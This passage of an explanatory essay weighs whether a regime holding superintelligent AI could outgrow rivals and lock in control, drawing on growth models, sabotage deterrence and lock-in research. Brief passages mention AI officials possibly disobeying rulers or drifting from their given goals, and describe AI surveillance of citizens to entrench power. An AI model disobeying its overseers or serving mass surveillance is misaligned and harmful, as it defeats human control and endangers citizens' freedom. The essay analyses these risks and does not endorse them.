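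Davidson answered that the followers would also have powerful AI, perhaps six months behind the best, and might be able to rent the leader's. The two came closer to agreeing on what the outcome depends on. At some point AI software will improve more slowly, and followers will then catch up in software. If the leader has already built more than half of the world's useful factories and robots by then, followers will have caught up too late to prevent it from dominating the economy. If construction will continue for years, followers can share in it.

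Factories now take a year or more to build, so a lead of a few months would probably not be enough for a country with a fifth of the world's output to dominate the world economy, though a lead of several years might be. A fast takeover therefore depends on superintelligence finding much quicker ways to build things. That is possible, but nobody can check it yet.

### Whether a dictator could keep the technology at home

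Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it, and that the American political system would make this difficult. Companies would lobby to sell abroad, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He finds it easier to imagine such an effort by a group that had seized power in a coup, or by an alliance trying to hold back authoritarian countries. One reader, replying to Forethought's summary of the analysis, cautioned against contrasting the United States too sharply with "authoritarian countries", given some of the Trump administration's actions.

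A dictator seems better placed to make this effort. He can ban exports, close research journals and accept years of lost income without anyone's consent. If he controls all the superintelligences in the country, no competing AI company can undercut the ban.

But a poorer regime has more need to trade. It starts with fewer factories and may lack minerals or machine tools that only foreigners can supply. It could try to pay for them with medicines, films and software while keeping its robots at home. This would work as long as foreigners could not learn much from what they bought. Officials could also make fortunes by selling the forbidden technology, and dictators have trouble finding out what their officials are doing. Chinese smugglers have obtained several hundred thousand advanced chips despite American controls, and foreign smugglers would have at least as much reason to seek Chinese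 robots.

Secrecy would also mean giving up open publication, which would slow a ruler's own programme if he imposed it too early. If he waited, the programme would already have revealed much of its work. A dictator probably has an advantage in blocking copying, but mainly after machines have replaced most of the officials and engineers who could leak secrets.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

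All of this assumes that superintelligence makes growth extremely fast. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for "explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year, and estimated about even odds that AI would cause it by the end of this century.

Forecasts of economic growth from AI differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 percent a year or more with a scenario based on Daron Acemoglu's work, in which AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53 percent over ten years, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from. His forecast is for AI that takes over a limited set of tasks, so it is a poor guide to what superintelligence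 would do.

A more relevant objection comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, in which the weakest link limits the whole. A hospital with perfect, instant diagnosis still cannot treat more patients than its nurses can care for. In their model, if unlimited machine labour takes over tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

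(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily. If AI did all the mental work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20 percent.

This calculation assumes that the workers and equipment freed by AI do not move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model but let them move to the tasks that remain, which multiplies output by a further factor of 1 / (1 − s). If AI took over 90 percent of the economy and σ were one third, output would rise about threefold without this movement and about 32-fold with it. Few accountants could become nurses or electricians within a year, but many could within ten. A regime that had to overtake free societies during a short lead would therefore be closer to the threefold increase.

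Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, and found that American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes before 2060. Even then, growth eventually falls to a very low rate if a few essential tasks always need a person. Their examples are running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

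Any of several bottlenecks could limit growth the longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points to physical work, since a task that robots could never do affordably would hold back growth however much computing power a country had. Land, energy and minerals could also run short. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people will have to check what the machines do, so even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining human oversight would limit growth.

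A dictator could skip much of that checking. His economy might then grow faster than a careful rival's, but he would be less likely to notice that his AI was disobeying him or that his factories were producing the wrong things.

If the bottlenecks held the regime's growth to 10 percent a year while a rival grew at 3 percent, then by the simple catch-up formula the regime would take about eight years to match its rival's output if it started at 60 percent of that output, and more than 24 years if it started at 20 percent. Its rivals would have plenty of time to copy it. The old economic handicap would also matter for much longer, so the economists' doubts count against both of the last two steps in the argument.

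Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers, since disrupting one essential step can halt everything that depends on it. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack a country's financial system long before the same AI had doubled anyone's output.

### Resources that nobody owns

A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody yet controls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that people use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times the energy the world uses now, and much of the ocean lies outside any country's territory.

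Far more solar energy is available in space than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. Solar farms in space that captured a thousandth of that output, and turned a tenth of what they captured into useful work, would supply more than a billion times the energy people use today.

It is unclear whether a country could take more than its share of the resources in space. If the leader produced 60 percent of the world's output, its rivals might still claim 40 percent of the new resources, and its relative position would not change. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. If it could, a poorer regime would benefit, because launching early on a large scale would matter more than having a large economy.

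He is more confident that these resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Technology may eventually reach its limits, and followers would then catch up with a leader whose only advantage was better technology, but not with one that already held most of the solar system.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it would not stop a ruler who could defend what he had taken. The practical obstacle is that the first rockets and solar farms must be launched from Earth, where rivals can see them and perhaps shoot them down.

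### What rivals could do in time

Rivals would probably not wait to see who won. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The methods range from least to most violent:

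1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to spoil Iran's uranium enrichment.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.

Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and would itself be open to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, but that governments must work to keep it stable. Each side has to know what would provoke an attack, and inspectors have to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. Governments should also build these sites far from cities in case of a missile attack.

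The main weakness of relying on sabotage is timing. AI improves in many small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an act of war. A regime that had stolen a finished system could run it in data centres that looked ordinary from outside. If the system then went from human level to superintelligence within months, the regime's rivals might still be arguing about the evidence when sabotage stopped working.

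Either side could also sabotage the other. A poorer regime could damage an American project for much less than it would cost to build a matching one, and a year of spoiled training runs would more than cancel the American lead of a few months. A standoff that kept everyone from building superintelligence would prevent the regime from overtaking the United States, but one that only slowed the leader would help the regime.

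The other countries could also form a trade bloc and refuse to deal with the regime. A bloc with more than half of the world's output would eventually outgrow the regime if it got superintelligence soon enough. But every member would be tempted to break the embargo. If the regime offered a cure for Alzheimer's disease, or robots at a tenth of the usual price, the first country to accept would gain a great deal. The bloc would also have to act before the regime could manage without imports, when the danger still looked remote.

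Nuclear weapons limit both sides' ability to use force as a last resort. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued to Davidson that economic size no longer lets one country dictate to another. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States controls neither country. A regime that produced most of the world's output might be equally unable to control a nuclear-armed democracy. But if the regime also had nuclear weapons, the democracies could not safely bomb its factories while it pulled ahead.

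Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but he thinks a country with so large a lead would probably find a way around nuclear weapons eventually. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible ways, such as sensors that locate submarines and defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Davidson added that a country that controlled the resources of space would decide the long-term future even if a few nuclear states on Earth stayed independent. Nuclear weapons might therefore protect the regime's rivals for several more years, though perhaps not permanently.

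### Whether dominance would last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) bears on whether a regime that came to dominate would last. It examines whether a government run by AI would fall for the same reasons as past governments, which it lists as foreign interference, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion.

AI officials would not age, and the regime could keep copies of them in many places. If experience gradually changed how they behaved, the regime could have a fresh copy of the original system judge any important decision. It could also poll many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. It could even assign a machine to watch each citizen for signs of revolt.

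That last measure would have been unaffordable in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting computing power comparable to a human brain's then cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 1.4 billion people around the clock would have cost about $123 trillion a year, six times China's output in 2026. They expected the price to fall steeply. If it fell to a hundredth of that level, the surveillance would cost $1.2 trillion a year, which an economy that had doubled several times could easily afford.

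An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging. This suggests that the life-extending drug Caplan worried about would help a typical regime less than soldiers who never disobey. Stalin and Mao, however, did rule until they died.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, but they do not estimate how likely this is. They are least sure that engineers can make AI systems keep the goals they are given. They assume that the institution starts with uncontested economic and military dominance. A regime that produced 60 percent of the world's output but still faced nuclear-armed rivals would not meet that condition.

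An authoritarian state could work towards dominance of the economy in stages. A ruler might first make his government secure for a few decades, then use that time to make it secure for centuries. The first stage would be the most dangerous, because fast AI could pack as many inventions and power struggles into a few years as earlier societies saw in centuries.

If the regime could not be sure its AI officials would stay loyal as they learned new things, it could stop most research and keep everything as it was. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make lasting control much easier. But a regime that stopped research while it still had capable rivals would fall behind them, as isolated dictatorships did in the twentieth century.
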